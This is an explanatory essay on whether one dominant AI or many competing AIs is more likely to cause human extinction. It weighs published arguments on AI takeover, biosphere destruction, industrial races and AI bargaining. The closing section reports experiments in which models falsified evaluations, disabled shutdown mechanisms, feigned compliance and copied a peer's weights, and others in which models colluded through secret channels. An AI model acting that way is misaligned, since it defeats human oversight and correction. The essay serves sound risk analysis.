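# Is one dominant AI or many competing AIs more likely to cause human extinction? How the answer depends on whom the AIs serve

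## The two questions: how many AIs there are, and whom they serve

Researchers have argued for more than a decade that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. The idea reached a wide public in May 2023, when hundreds of experts signed an open letter calling the risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) counts the letter among several signs of growing concern. Much of the worry is about future "superintelligent" systems, meaning systems far more capable than people. People who share this worry disagree about whether humanity would be in more danger if one such system ran the world or if many of them competed.

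The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, tentatively prefer many AIs. They imagine that each new AI has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values, so a large population of AIs would contain some that take people's side. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is far more pessimistic about having many AIs, but it assumes that every AI obeys a human owner, and the danger is that one owner orders an attack. The economist Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, assumes AIs that give human welfare no weight and still finds that people are better off with rival AIs than under a monopolist. Thompson and the LessWrong essay don't quite contradict each other, because Thompson's AIs work for nobody, while those in the essay work for people who have reason to fear one another.

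### One AI or many

The terms "unipolar" and "multipolar" come from the study of international relations, where scholars call a world unipolar, bipolar or multipolar if it has one, two or more than two centres of power (EA Forum, 2021). Writers on AI usually count bipolar worlds as multipolar. In a unipolar world, a single AI, or a single group equipped with AI, holds effectively all power, and that AI is the dominant AI. In a multipolar world, several AIs or AI-equipped groups hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gave the unipolar case its older name, "singleton". A singleton is a world order in which one decision-making agency at the top can stop any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of the world.

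These are the ends of a scale. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, another forum essay, describes one extreme as a superintelligent system under one global authority that keeps order by surveillance, and the other as a diverse network of AI agents and human actors. Many arrangements lie between them, such as a leading state that could beat any one rival but would lose to all of them together.

The number of poles is also different from the number of programs. Ten thousand copies of a model that take orders from one government make up one pole. If several AIs set up a common authority that can overrule each of them, their world is unipolar. Critch and Krueger (2020) note in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a research agenda on extinction risk, that it can be useful to view the same collection of machines either as many interacting systems or as one composite system.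 The comparison of dangers depends on whether anyone can overrule everyone else.

Critch and Krueger expect one powerful AI to turn into many, for four reasons. Outsiders will want a share in controlling it, its creators may disagree about how to use it, the creators can make money by selling copies, and other research groups will imitate it. The first two reasons add people who give orders, and only the last two add AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe a pressure in the other direction, since the first powerful AI has a motive to disable its rivals before they can protect themselves. In their simplest model, it ends up alone if it can prepare an attack before its rival, which starts later, can prepare a defence. The result depends heavily on the rival's delay and on how long each side's preparations take. If the average delay is 60 units of time, the attack takes 6 to prepare and the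 defence takes 3, a single winner is almost certain. Cutting the delay to 15 and lengthening the attack preparation to 30 lowers the chance to about 0.3 percent. Nobody knows the real values. The comparison of one AI with many is meant to settle how dangerous each world would be, which is a separate problem from how likely each one is.

### Aligned with whom

Economists call someone who delegates a task to another a principal. Here, a principal is the person, firm or state on whose behalf an AI acts. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), by the economist Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit, applies the term to AI. It treats a system as pursuing a goal whenever that description is an efficient way to predict what the system will do next, just as one might predict a pedestrian's movements at a crossing by supposing that the person means to cross. Describing an AI this way doesn't assume anything about its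 inner life.

The best-known definition of alignment leaves open whom the AI serves. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, the researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with an operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". An AI can meet this definition even if H wants something terrible for everybody else. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Christiano gave much the same definition with "we" in place of H, then described the typical bad case as an AI working at cross purposes to humanity. The shift from H to "we" to humanity is easy to make in conversation, and it causes much of the confusion about one AI versus many.

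Calling an AI "aligned" is uninformative without saying whom it is aligned with, and that need not be a human. A footnote in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of Bob, whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible, and who builds Fred, who has the same aim. By Carlsmith's definition, Fred is fully aligned with Bob as long as Fred keeps trying to maximize paperclips.

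Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds of alignment. An AI is *directly* aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of any harm to third parties. It is *socially* aligned if it pursues the broader goals of society and takes account of everyone it affects. They illustrate the difference with two developers. Ted wants a program that screens job applications without racial bias. He leaves race out of the data, but the program infers it from names, addresses and schools and reproduces the bias, so direct alignment fails. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and keeps running it after he learns that it is driving them to political extremes. This is a failure of social alignment, since the system does what Mark wants. Better engineering would not have fixed it, because engineering can improve only how Mark works out his goal,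 conveys it to the system and has the system act on it.

Making all of humanity the principal would still require a decision about how much each person counts, and people disagree about that as well. The decision is needed because of how preferences are usually combined. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the usual approach, in which an AI with one principal should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible, and an AI with several should do the same for their preferences added together. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) argues that an AI can hardly be aligned with humans in general if people are not aligned with each other at any level above the individual. Korinek and Balwit accept that the ideal version of social alignment is out of reach, and look to norms, laws and markets to supply a workable part of it.

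For these reasons, the narrow meaning is safer. An aligned AI does what its principal wants, whether that helps or harms other people. A misaligned AI pursues goals that no human principal gave it or would endorse. Misalignment also differs from incompetence. Carlsmith points out that a trading system that loses money while trying to make it has merely failed, whereas misaligned behaviour is often highly competent, like a heat-seeking missile chasing the wrong target.

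Some papers use "aligned" differently. Critch and Krueger call an AI "prepotent" if it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and people could not stop it. They call a prepotent AI misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment. By that standard, a prepotent AI that obeys its owner to the letter is misaligned if its factories poison the air and kill everyone, even though it is aligned in the narrow sense. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use "aligned AI" to mean one that shares humanity's values, which is also a much stronger condition than obedience to an owner.

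Researchers disagree about how much safer we would be if AIs obeyed their owners. Critch and Krueger sort the possibilities by the number of people giving orders and the number of AIs taking them, from single/single (one human, one AI) to multi/multi (many of each), and complain that most safety research has looked only at the single/single case. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise argue that alignment alone removes only one of several catastrophic risks. Even if each AI follows its own user's intentions, competition may push everyone to hand over more decisions until people no longer control the result. Carlsmith puts more emphasis on the single/single problem, and writes that he would feel "substantially better" about the situation if it were solved. Both sides could be right if obedience removed a large share of the danger but left another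 large share. Which share is larger depends on what the owners would do with obedient AIs.

### Losing power and dying out

Much of the writing on AI risk is about "existential catastrophe", a broader term than extinction. Hadshar cites the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes futures in which people survive but have no say in what happens. Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human control over the future, and people may survive it. In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later at more than 10 percent. The argument behind those figures only goes as far as disempowerment, so they are not estimates of the chance that everyone dies.

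For Carlsmith, the central risk is that practically all humans permanently lose power, "whether at the hands of one AI system, or many". Chimpanzees, for comparison, have no control over their own fate, even though no single person or institution rules the world and humans constantly quarrel among themselves. A balance of power protects those who have some power, but it may do nothing for the rest.

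Chimpanzees are still alive, so the analogy supports a conclusion about power but doesn't settle whether humans would survive. Humans can also go extinct without first losing control. Critch and Krueger mention, but do not pursue, a category of AI that would lead humanity to extinction even though people could have stopped at every point along the way. This is a natural worry where humans own the AIs and keep giving them orders.

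With one dominant AI, it also matters whether the AI has a human principal. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could end the present system of independent states and put itself at the top of a hierarchy. If the superintelligence escaped control, it could take the top position itself. There is one ruler in either case, but if the state rules, most people have lost power to other people, and some human still decides how much pollution is acceptable.

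### How industry could kill everyone by accident

Side-effect extinction is the unintended death of all humans from industry that ruins air, water, land or climate. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, air and water free of many poisons, and temperature, air pressure and radiation within narrow limits. Critch and Krueger point out that machines can already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars, where a person would survive only as long as life-support equipment kept working. An automated economy could therefore keep running after changing the atmosphere or heating the planet beyond what people can bear. Carlsmith lists "sufficient indifference" to food, water, air, energy and a habitable climate among the ways AIs could destroy humanity, alongside deliberate attacks on those things. Although any particular route to disaster may be improbable, people need all of these conditions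 at once, so a change that compounds for long enough has many chances to break one of them.

Critch and Krueger go further with their Human Fragility Argument. They argue that most possible states of the Earth would be fatal to people, so prepotent AI released without any effort to make it safe would probably produce one of those states, just as a randomly generated planet would probably be uninhabitable. This argument is weaker than the physical facts it starts from, because industry begins on a habitable Earth and alters it by particular steps, and the number of possible end states is little guide to how likely each one is. Critch and Krueger say the risk depends on how much coordinated effort goes into safety, and they decline to estimate it. The physical facts support a more modest claim, that if machine industry grows large enough, people will survive only if someone or something keeps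 it within limits. Whether an AI has any reason to do so depends on whom it serves, and whether it can do so without losing out may depend on its rivals.

### Five worlds

Crossing the number of AIs with their loyalties gives four worlds. A fifth, the mixed world, has AIs of both kinds.

| World | Distribution of power | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| One AI serving no human | Unipolar | A dominant AI pursues goals that no human gave it or would endorse. |
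| Many AIs serving no human | Multipolar | Several misaligned AIs trade, compete or fight, and none can overrule the rest. |
| One AI serving its owners | Unipolar | A dominant AI does what one person, firm or state wants, and everyone else lives with the results. |
| Many AIs serving rival owners | Multipolar | Each AI works faithfully for its own firm or state, and the owners' interests clash. |
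| A mixture | Multipolar | Some AIs answer to human principals, while others of comparable power answer to none. |

A fair comparison changes one factor at a time and uses equally capable AIs on both sides. To isolate the effect of the number of AIs, one should compare a single misaligned AI with many misaligned AIs, or a single AI that serves its owners with many that serve rival owners. To isolate the effect of loyalty, one should keep the number fixed and change whom the AIs serve. Comparing a rogue dominant AI with many obedient ones changes both factors, so any difference in extinction risk could come from either.

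The mixed world has no exact unipolar counterpart, because a single AI cannot be a population of which one tenth is aligned. The nearest counterpart is a world ruled by one AI that may or may not be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make this comparison, holding the rate of alignment at ten percent throughout. With one AI, there is a ninety percent chance that the ruler is misaligned. A large population would almost certainly include some aligned AIs, but misaligned ones would outnumber them nine to one, and people's survival would depend on what the misaligned AIs do to the air and water that everyone shares.

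## One dominant AI that serves no human

A dominant AI that serves no human has no rivals or orders to consider, so whether anyone survives depends on how much it values human lives relative to its other goals. Researchers who expect extinction in this scenario mostly expect it as a side effect of the AI pursuing those goals.

### The argument from indifference

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, sets out the basic argument in *But why would the AI kill us?*. He considers an AI that is indifferent to people and can pursue its goals better with more resources. Such an AI could burn the biosphere for energy to think faster or launch space probes sooner. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the calculation, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight provides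 in a day. Probes that leave earlier can reach more galaxies, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant ones out of reach.

Soares argues that an indifferent AI would harvest the Earth's biosphere as well as the asteroids, even though the Earth is only a tiny part of what it could use. It would do so as long as the biosphere yielded more energy than the harvest used up. The AI could also end life on Earth without harvesting the biosphere, because the Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the Sun with collectors (a "Dyson sphere") or took the Sun apart for fuel.

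Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring people who are trying to evade surveillance. These deaths would be deliberate, so they would not count as side-effect extinction. The motive also looks weak for a truly dominant AI, which has much less to fear from people than an AI still fighting for its position. In the discussion below the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that several superintelligent police for every human being would use little energy compared with what human bodies need anyway. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another forum essay, likewise argues that once AIs have a large enough advantage, securing humanity's survival takes only a fraction of the resources they set aside for it.

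The AI might not keep people alive just because it could trade with them. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived, and which remain because some people enjoy having them around. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, makes the same point using the economists' law of comparative advantage in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). Under this law, two countries gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. But the law assumes that both countries continue to exist, and it does not guarantee that a trading partner's work is worth more than the land and sunlight the partner uses.

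So people would survive only if the AI had some reason to keep them, as horse lovers keep horses. Soares says his argument covers only an AI that is utterly indifferent. Most of the disagreement is about whether a misaligned AI would be that indifferent, which needs a separate argument.

### The price of sparing people

Christiano replied in a comment on Soares's essay that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humanity, mostly by saving time. An AI that builds as fast as it can will wreck the human habitat, and Christiano finds a climate ruined by rapid industry a more important and more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. Keeping the Earth livable would slow the AI down by "more like a month than a year", and he considers the energy in the biosphere negligible compared with that delay.

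A month's delay matters so little because the AI's plans are so long. An AI that intends to spread through many galaxies may be busy for more than a billion years, and a month is one part in twelve billion of a billion years. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a similar figure in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He expects a delay of probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, which would reduce what the AI eventually controls by well under a billionth.

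Greenblatt also distinguishes several ways an AI could spare people. Preserving the Earth roughly as it is would take the most resources, though probably still less than a billionth of the AI's total. Moving everyone into shelters and then letting industry boil the oceans would take less. Scanning people's brains and running them as software would take the least, perhaps a trillionth. An AI could therefore decide to keep humans alive and still destroy almost everything else that lives on Earth.

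Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic than Christiano, also thinks an AI would lose very little by sparing humanity. He calculates that the Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere for the Earth would lose that share of its solar energy. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Yudkowsky argues that Arnault will not send you $77 because you ask. Commenters objected that Arnault does give large sums to charity, and that people would only be asking the AI to leave them something they already have. Yudkowsky's narrower point is that an AI would not accept even a tiny loss to spare people unless it cared at least a little about doing so.

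The AI loses this little by waiting only because it has no rival. If a sole AI waits a month, the asteroids, the Sun and nearly all the galaxies are still there when it resumes. If it had rivals, they could take a large share of these resources in that month. Christiano thinks people are more likely to die from conflict among AIs than from one AI's indifference. Soares doubts that there will be long fights over resources, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly.

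Suppose a dominant AI places a value *v* on human survival and would give up *c* by sparing humans, both measured as fractions of the value of everything it could otherwise have. It spares them if *v* is greater than *c*. If *c* is between a billionth and a trillionth, a very faint preference for their survival is enough, but if *v* is exactly zero, everyone dies however small *c* is. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano notes that human societies would willingly spend much more than that on things such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. But a slight preference for humans to be gone, or for the Earth to be one giant data centre, would also be enough to make the AI kill them.

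A reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that even a billionth of the reachable universe might be an entire galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys peaches every time, rather than spending one percent of the fruit budget on apples. An AI that mildly liked people might likewise prefer what it could build with the extra galaxy to keeping them alive. Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he means a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources when the choice actually comes up. He added that even fairly utilitarian people probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. This clarifies his assumption but also makes it more demanding, because an AI could have some liking for humans without being willing to give up a galaxy for them.

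### Would a misaligned AI care at all?

Soares thinks that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". He cites the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, so a smarter AI need not be kinder. He also cites the fragility of value, the idea that a future shaped by most human values but missing one of them could still be worthless. Soares grants that an AI might well care slightly about something *resembling* humans, but he expects it to build its own preferred version rather than keep existing humans alive, much as people who love nature might remodel it to end the suffering of wild animals.

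Yudkowsky and Soares brought these ideas to a wide audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Kraus, 2025). They illustrate this with a story in which a single AI, Sable, escapes its developer, starts a pandemic, makes itself superintelligent and covers the planet with power plants and solar panels. In the review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus objects that nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, or how society will change before anyone builds superintelligence. These are good reasons to doubt that a misaligned AI will come to dominate, but they give less reason to expect humans to survive if one does.

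The AI in the book could cause human extinction without malice. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) recounts the comparison with orangutans, which most people don't wish to harm, although people destroy their forests to use the land. The comparison fits one dominant AI imperfectly, because the people who clear forests compete with one another for land and income, and anyone who holds back loses something to the rest. A dominant AI in their place would have no competitors, so it would clear the forest only if it cared less about the orangutans than about avoiding a very small delay.

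Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the hope that an AI would care slightly about humans in the book's online supplement, on the page *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. They imagine an AI that picks up millions of preferences from its training, including one for "free people getting what they want", and spends a billionth of the universe on it. They consider even this hope an illusion, because an AI's preferences would distort one another and the phrase can be read in many ways. The AI might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might decide that nearly all life forms count as people and build a paradise for nematodes. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. On another page, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone". They don't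 claim complete certainty, though, and compare the book's title to a warning shouted at a friend who is about to drink poison.

Several of these examples are horrible futures in which people are still alive. An AI that freezes human morality in the 2020s, for instance, has not caused extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly explaining why an AI that cared slightly about people would not give them a *good* future, and there are many more ways to survive than to flourish. They also think a few happy humans in a terrarium is an unlikely outcome, but their examples support that conclusion less well.

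A commenter beneath Soares's essay suggested that an AI trained on human culture might come to respect the boundaries of other beings, which might be easier to acquire than love of humanity. Such an AI would not want to create humans if none existed, but it would avoid harming the ones already here, and it would treat a species of intelligent octopuses the same way. In a separate exchange with Christiano, Soares moved somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would keep existing people around but warp them to suit its preferences. Neither side has much evidence. Humans are the only minds of roughly the right kind that anyone has observed, and they do show some restraint towards weaker creatures, but nobody knows whether training would reproduce that restraint or make it last.

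### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

Greenblatt turned these considerations into probabilities, in what he calls "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. He assumes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power, and he defines extinction as every human dying within 300 years as a result. He counts it as death if an AI alters someone beyond recognition without consent, but a future populated only by people who willingly became software would count as survival.

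Greenblatt first gives an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. They might care about people, or someone else might offer them something in return. The offer could come from aliens whom the AIs meet later, or from distant parties to "acausal trade", a bargain in which the two sides never communicate but each acts on its prediction of what the other would do. When a reader asked how much each source contributed, Greenblatt guessed 60 percent for trade and 40 percent for the AI's own preferences. Soares has written that one version of the acausal idea looks like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he examines it, so he would reject part of the 85 percent.

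Greenblatt then allows about a 20 percent chance that a slight motive is not enough. An impatient AI might mind a month's delay far more than an AI that cared only about the long run. Several AIs might be caught in an industrial race and unable to coordinate. Or an AI might never get round to it, as human organisations are usually bad at tiny good deeds unrelated to their main business. Multiplying the 0.85 chance that a slight motive exists by the 0.8 chance that it suffices gives 0.68, which he rounds to 70 percent.

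He adjusts this for a 30 percent chance that the motive is large, meaning worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, since a large motive would overcome most of these obstacles. That lowers the 20 percent to about 15 percent. The product becomes 0.85 times 0.85, or roughly 0.72, so nothing restrains industry in about 28 percent of takeovers. Because some AIs might not want to expand quickly, Greenblatt settles on a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people and a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

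He does not explain how he gets from 25 to 15. The second figure is also the share of takeovers in which the AIs have no motive at all to spare people, and by his own account nearly all of those should end in extinction. If he got 15 that way, the cases in which AIs care slightly but fail to act on it add almost nothing to the chance of extinction, and that contribution seems too low.

An AI might also kill people for two reasons unrelated to industry. Training might give it a specific and unpleasant preference about humans, who feature heavily in its data, or another power might reward it for harming people as a threat. Greenblatt considers this unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on less specific ones. The number of deaths in the takeover itself is harder to estimate. A weak AI may have to kill many people to be sure of winning, while a strong one could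 win with hardly any deaths and might want human allies for a while.

| Cause of death | Wider toll | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die | 15% |
| Active motives to kill or alter people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industry has not killed everyone | 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The last column adds up to 24 percent, which Greenblatt rounds to about 25. (Treating the three causes as independent would give between 22 and 23.) In the remaining 75 percent of takeovers, he expects about 35 percent of people to die on average, which adds about 26 points. Expected deaths therefore come to about half of everyone alive. Christiano similarly guessed that the chance of a takeover killing billions is nearer to 50 percent than to 99.

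The result is very sensitive to the first step, so people who agree about the physics and the economics can reach very different estimates if they disagree about the psychology of an AI that nobody has built yet. A reader of Redwood Research's copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* accepted the general argument but could not put the chance of slight care above 10 to 15 percent, with about 1 percent from the AI's own preferences, 1 percent from acausal trade with humans elsewhere, and 5 to 10 percent from dealings with aliens. Using 15 percent for Greenblatt's first step and leaving the second unchanged lowers the chance that a motive exists and suffices from 72 percent to about 13 percent. Nothing would then restrain industry in roughly seven out of eight takeovers.

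Greenblatt's 25 percent estimate also covers takeovers by a group of AIs, not just by one. One of his reasons why slight care for humans might not protect them is an industrial race, which requires at least two AIs. He adds that many rogue AIs would make mass killing during the takeover more likely, since one of them might gain from releasing a pandemic. And if several AIs hold power and cannot coordinate, rapid expansion happens as soon as some of them want it, whereas a dominant AI that disliked change could leave things as they were. These points suggest that his estimate for a single AI should be lower than 25 percent, though he does not give one.

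His numbers do limit how much lower it could be. Suppose that industrial races explained every case in which slight care fails, and that a lone AI is as likely to care as a group. Removing the rivals would then cut the share of takeovers in which nothing restrains industry from about 28 percent to 15, because an AI without rivals would lose little by being kind. The share would fall no further, because removing rivals does not give a motive to AIs that have none.

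### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin, another writer on AI risk, argued in 2026 that Greenblatt gives too much probability to intermediate death tolls. Levin expects either relatively few deaths or something close to extinction. He gives a 29 percent chance that humanity goes extinct or survives only as a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8 percent chance that superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. These figures include futures in which people keep control. Given a takeover, his expected death toll is around 89 percent of people, compared with Greenblatt's 50 percent.

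The 89 percent follows if we assume that takeovers account for exactly the first two outcomes and that the second kills half of humanity on average. The calculation is then (29 + 4) / 37. Under those assumptions, almost all the futures with few deaths are ones without a takeover, and an AI takeover leads to extinction or near-extinction about 78 percent of the time. Greenblatt's 25 percent is not directly comparable, because he would count the people in the zoo as survivors.

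Levin's main reason is that people would fight back. If the oceans were about to boil, humans would resist desperately, and either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. For billions to die by accident while others survived, the AI would have to care enough about people to take power without killing them, but not enough to avoid killing billions afterwards. That combination is odd, which counts against the middle outcomes. But the argument applies best to an AI that has not yet won. A dominant AI could put people in shelters before it heated the oceans, and by Shulman's estimate it could police them using almost none of its resources.

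He also argues that defences tend to hold and then collapse. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until patients overwhelm them, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until the army loses. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, but about half the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Levin calls the airliner analogy loose, and it is, because the forces in a crash do not depend on whether anybody wants the passengers to live.

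Levin's remaining argument bears more directly on a dominant AI. Greenblatt and Christiano picture an AI that weighs a month's delay against its long-run share of the galaxies. Levin observes that when present-day AIs defy people, they have usually lapsed into hallucinatory, psychotic or knowingly malicious behavior. He imagines a superintelligence that runs a physics experiment, finds that the result overturns its understanding of the world, and sets about killing everyone despite great losses and risk to itself. An AI like that would not weigh what it loses by sparing people, so the smallness of that loss would not protect them.

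## Many competing AIs that serve no human

Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely cause of human extinction if AIs take over. To win, these AIs might have to grow fast or seize resources from people. He thinks killings by weak AIs during the takeover and AI goals incompatible with human survival are less likely causes, and that pure indifference is the least likely of the four.

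He puts conflict first because moving a few days faster hardly changes how much the AIs get in total, but can change each AI's share.

### What a month's delay costs when there is a rival

For example, two misaligned AIs might have industries of equal size that each double every two months. If one AI pauses growth for a month to keep the Earth habitable, the other's industry becomes about 1.41 times as large (the square root of two) and stays that much larger after the first resumes growing. The first AI's share of the total falls from 50 percent to 1/(1 + 1.41), or about 41 percent. In general, an AI that pauses for a time *d* while a rival of equal initial size doubles every *T* ends up with a share of 1/(1 + 2^(*d*/*T*)).

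| Doubling time | Share of an AI that waits a month alone |
|---|---|
| One year | 48.6% |
| Two months | 41.4% |
| One month | 33.3% |
| One week | 4.7% |

A dominant AI that waits a month loses about one part in twelve billion of a plan lasting a billion years. The AI in the two-month row, which has one rival, loses 17 percent of what it would otherwise have had, a fraction about two billion times as large. Further rivals add less to the loss than the first one does. If ten equal AIs were racing, the one that waited would lose 27 percent of its share, and the loss would stay below 30 percent however many rivals there were.

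By the same arithmetic, if industries double every two months, a two-day head start raises an AI's share only from 50 to 50.6 percent. Christiano's claim depends on a few days mattering much, and for that, industries would have to double every few days, or a small lead would have to decide a winner-take-all war. Either could happen. Distant galaxies might also go to whichever AI's probes arrive first, in which case an AI could lose nearly all of them through a short delay.

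One AI waiting may also fail to save anyone, because everyone shares the same air and oceans. If its rival keeps building, people die anyway, and the AI that waited has given up part of its share for no benefit. People survive only if both AIs hold back. Each then keeps its half and loses almost nothing, but either could gain 8.6 percentage points by breaking the truce. Suppose each AI values human survival as much as one percent of everything there is to own. Both would prefer the truce to a race that kills everyone, but each would do even better by breaking it. The result is a bargaining failure, an outcome that every party likes less than some agreement they could have made. A single AI that valued human survival as much would readily spare people.

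Cheating is less tempting if the AIs can watch each other. In the two-month example, the cheater gains about 0.3 points instead of 8.6 if the other AI notices within a day and starts growing again. Industry large enough to boil oceans would be hard to hide, though its early stages might not be.

An AI could also build shelters for people while it kept expanding. If it used a thousandth of its industry for this at the start, it would fall about two hours behind its rival and lose a fortieth of a percentage point. So a race could ruin the surface of the Earth without killing everyone, provided that at least one AI cared a little about people and the others left the shelters alone. The resources needed for shelters matter for Greenblatt's argument in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, since he expects an uncoordinated race to stop AIs that care slightly about humans from keeping them alive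 only if doing so would take a substantial fraction of any one AI's resources.

### Greenblatt's estimate if a race is certain

Greenblatt estimates an 85 percent chance that a slight motive to spare people exists, and a 20 percent chance that such a motive would not be enough. The 20 percent covers impatient and careless AIs as well as industrial races, so it should be higher if a race were certain. If it were 60 percent, a figure chosen here for illustration, the chance that the motive exists and is enough would fall from about 70 percent to 34 percent (0.85 × 0.4).

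The right figure could be well below 60 percent if shelters are cheap, or well above it if industries double every week. If it were 40 percent, the product would be 51 percent. None of these figures is an estimate of the chance of extinction, because some people might survive even if nothing restrained industry.

A race that is certain to happen also weakens Greenblatt's adjustment for AIs with a *large* motive to keep people alive, meaning one worth more than a thousandth of their resources. In the two-month example, an AI would keep an unmonitored truce only if it valued human survival at more than 8.6 percent of its resources. If rivals could detect a breach and respond within about eight hours, a thousandth of its resources would be enough.

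### Bargains and mergers

Political scientists often explain wars that leave both sides worse off by pointing out that each side has reasons to hide its real strength and neither can bind itself to keep a promise. AIs might overcome both problems, because they could let each other inspect their code and might predict well enough to agree on each side's chance of winning. If both accepted that one of them had a 60 percent chance, they could skip the war and build a joint successor that gave 60 percent of the weight to that AI's goals and 40 percent to the other's. Forum writers call this a "values handshake".

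After a complete handshake the world is unipolar, and the month's delay again sacrifices almost nothing. But today's AIs are neural networks whose goals nobody can reliably read, so neither side could be sure what it was merging with. Either might keep a hidden copy of itself with its old goals. Building a successor together would be easier than merging two existing minds, though each side would still have to check that the other hadn't rigged it. They would also have to settle this before fast-growing industry did its damage, and an AI that was falling behind might prefer to attack while it still could.

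If such bargains work, people could be better off with many misaligned AIs than with one. The sceptical reader of Greenblatt's notes gave a single AI at most a 15 percent chance of caring even slightly about people. If ten AIs with independent goals each had a 15 percent chance, the chance that at least one cared would be about 80 percent (1 − 0.85^10). The others would lose less than a billionth of their resources by sparing people, so the one that cared could compensate them with a tiny part of its share.

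The calculation depends heavily on whether each AI cares independently of the others. Developers train their models on similar data by similar methods, so ten AIs might all care or all not care. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that misalignment that arises while AIs are at work might be correlated across copies. A larger population is also more likely to include an AI that wants people dead, or one that threatens to kill them to extract concessions from the AI that cares. Still, the benefit of having many AIs is large enough that someone who expects AIs to bargain well, and doubts that any given AI will care, should prefer many to one.

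### How current AIs treat one another

Several experiments from 2026 tested whether AIs cooperate without being told to. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues gave eight leading models tasks that would lead to another AI being shut down. The researchers told the models about past dealings with that AI but never asked them to protect it. All eight sometimes protected it anyway. The models falsified evaluations, disabled shutdown mechanisms, pretended to comply and copied the other AI's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. Rates of such behavior reached 99 percent in some conditions, and the models protected the other AI more strongly if it had been cooperative.

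The researchers suggested, in remarks quoted by Fortune (2026), that the cause might be a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". Solidarity would help AIs combine against people, while a general aversion to harm might protect people too. In a follow-up experiment, four models protected a human employee facing dismissal about as much as they had protected the threatened AI, which counts against solidarity. The result is also a mildly encouraging sign that AIs might care about people at all, although protecting a colleague's job is very different from slowing an industrial expansion.

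Models also join alliances against other AIs. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) placed language models in two four-player games. In one, players bluff at cards. In the other, they gather apples that stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river, so each player gains by leaving the cleaning to the rest. The researchers offered a player a secret channel or secret advice to share with one partner, and said that this was unfair to the others. Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused this offer, but often accepted when it didn't mention unfairness. Only four small models played the games, and those that formed alliances coordinated against the other players and did better than them.

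Alliances of this kind would not end an industrial race. Two AIs that cooperate against a third still have to keep up with it, and they may grow faster together than either would alone. People would need an agreement that covers every AI able to ruin the air.

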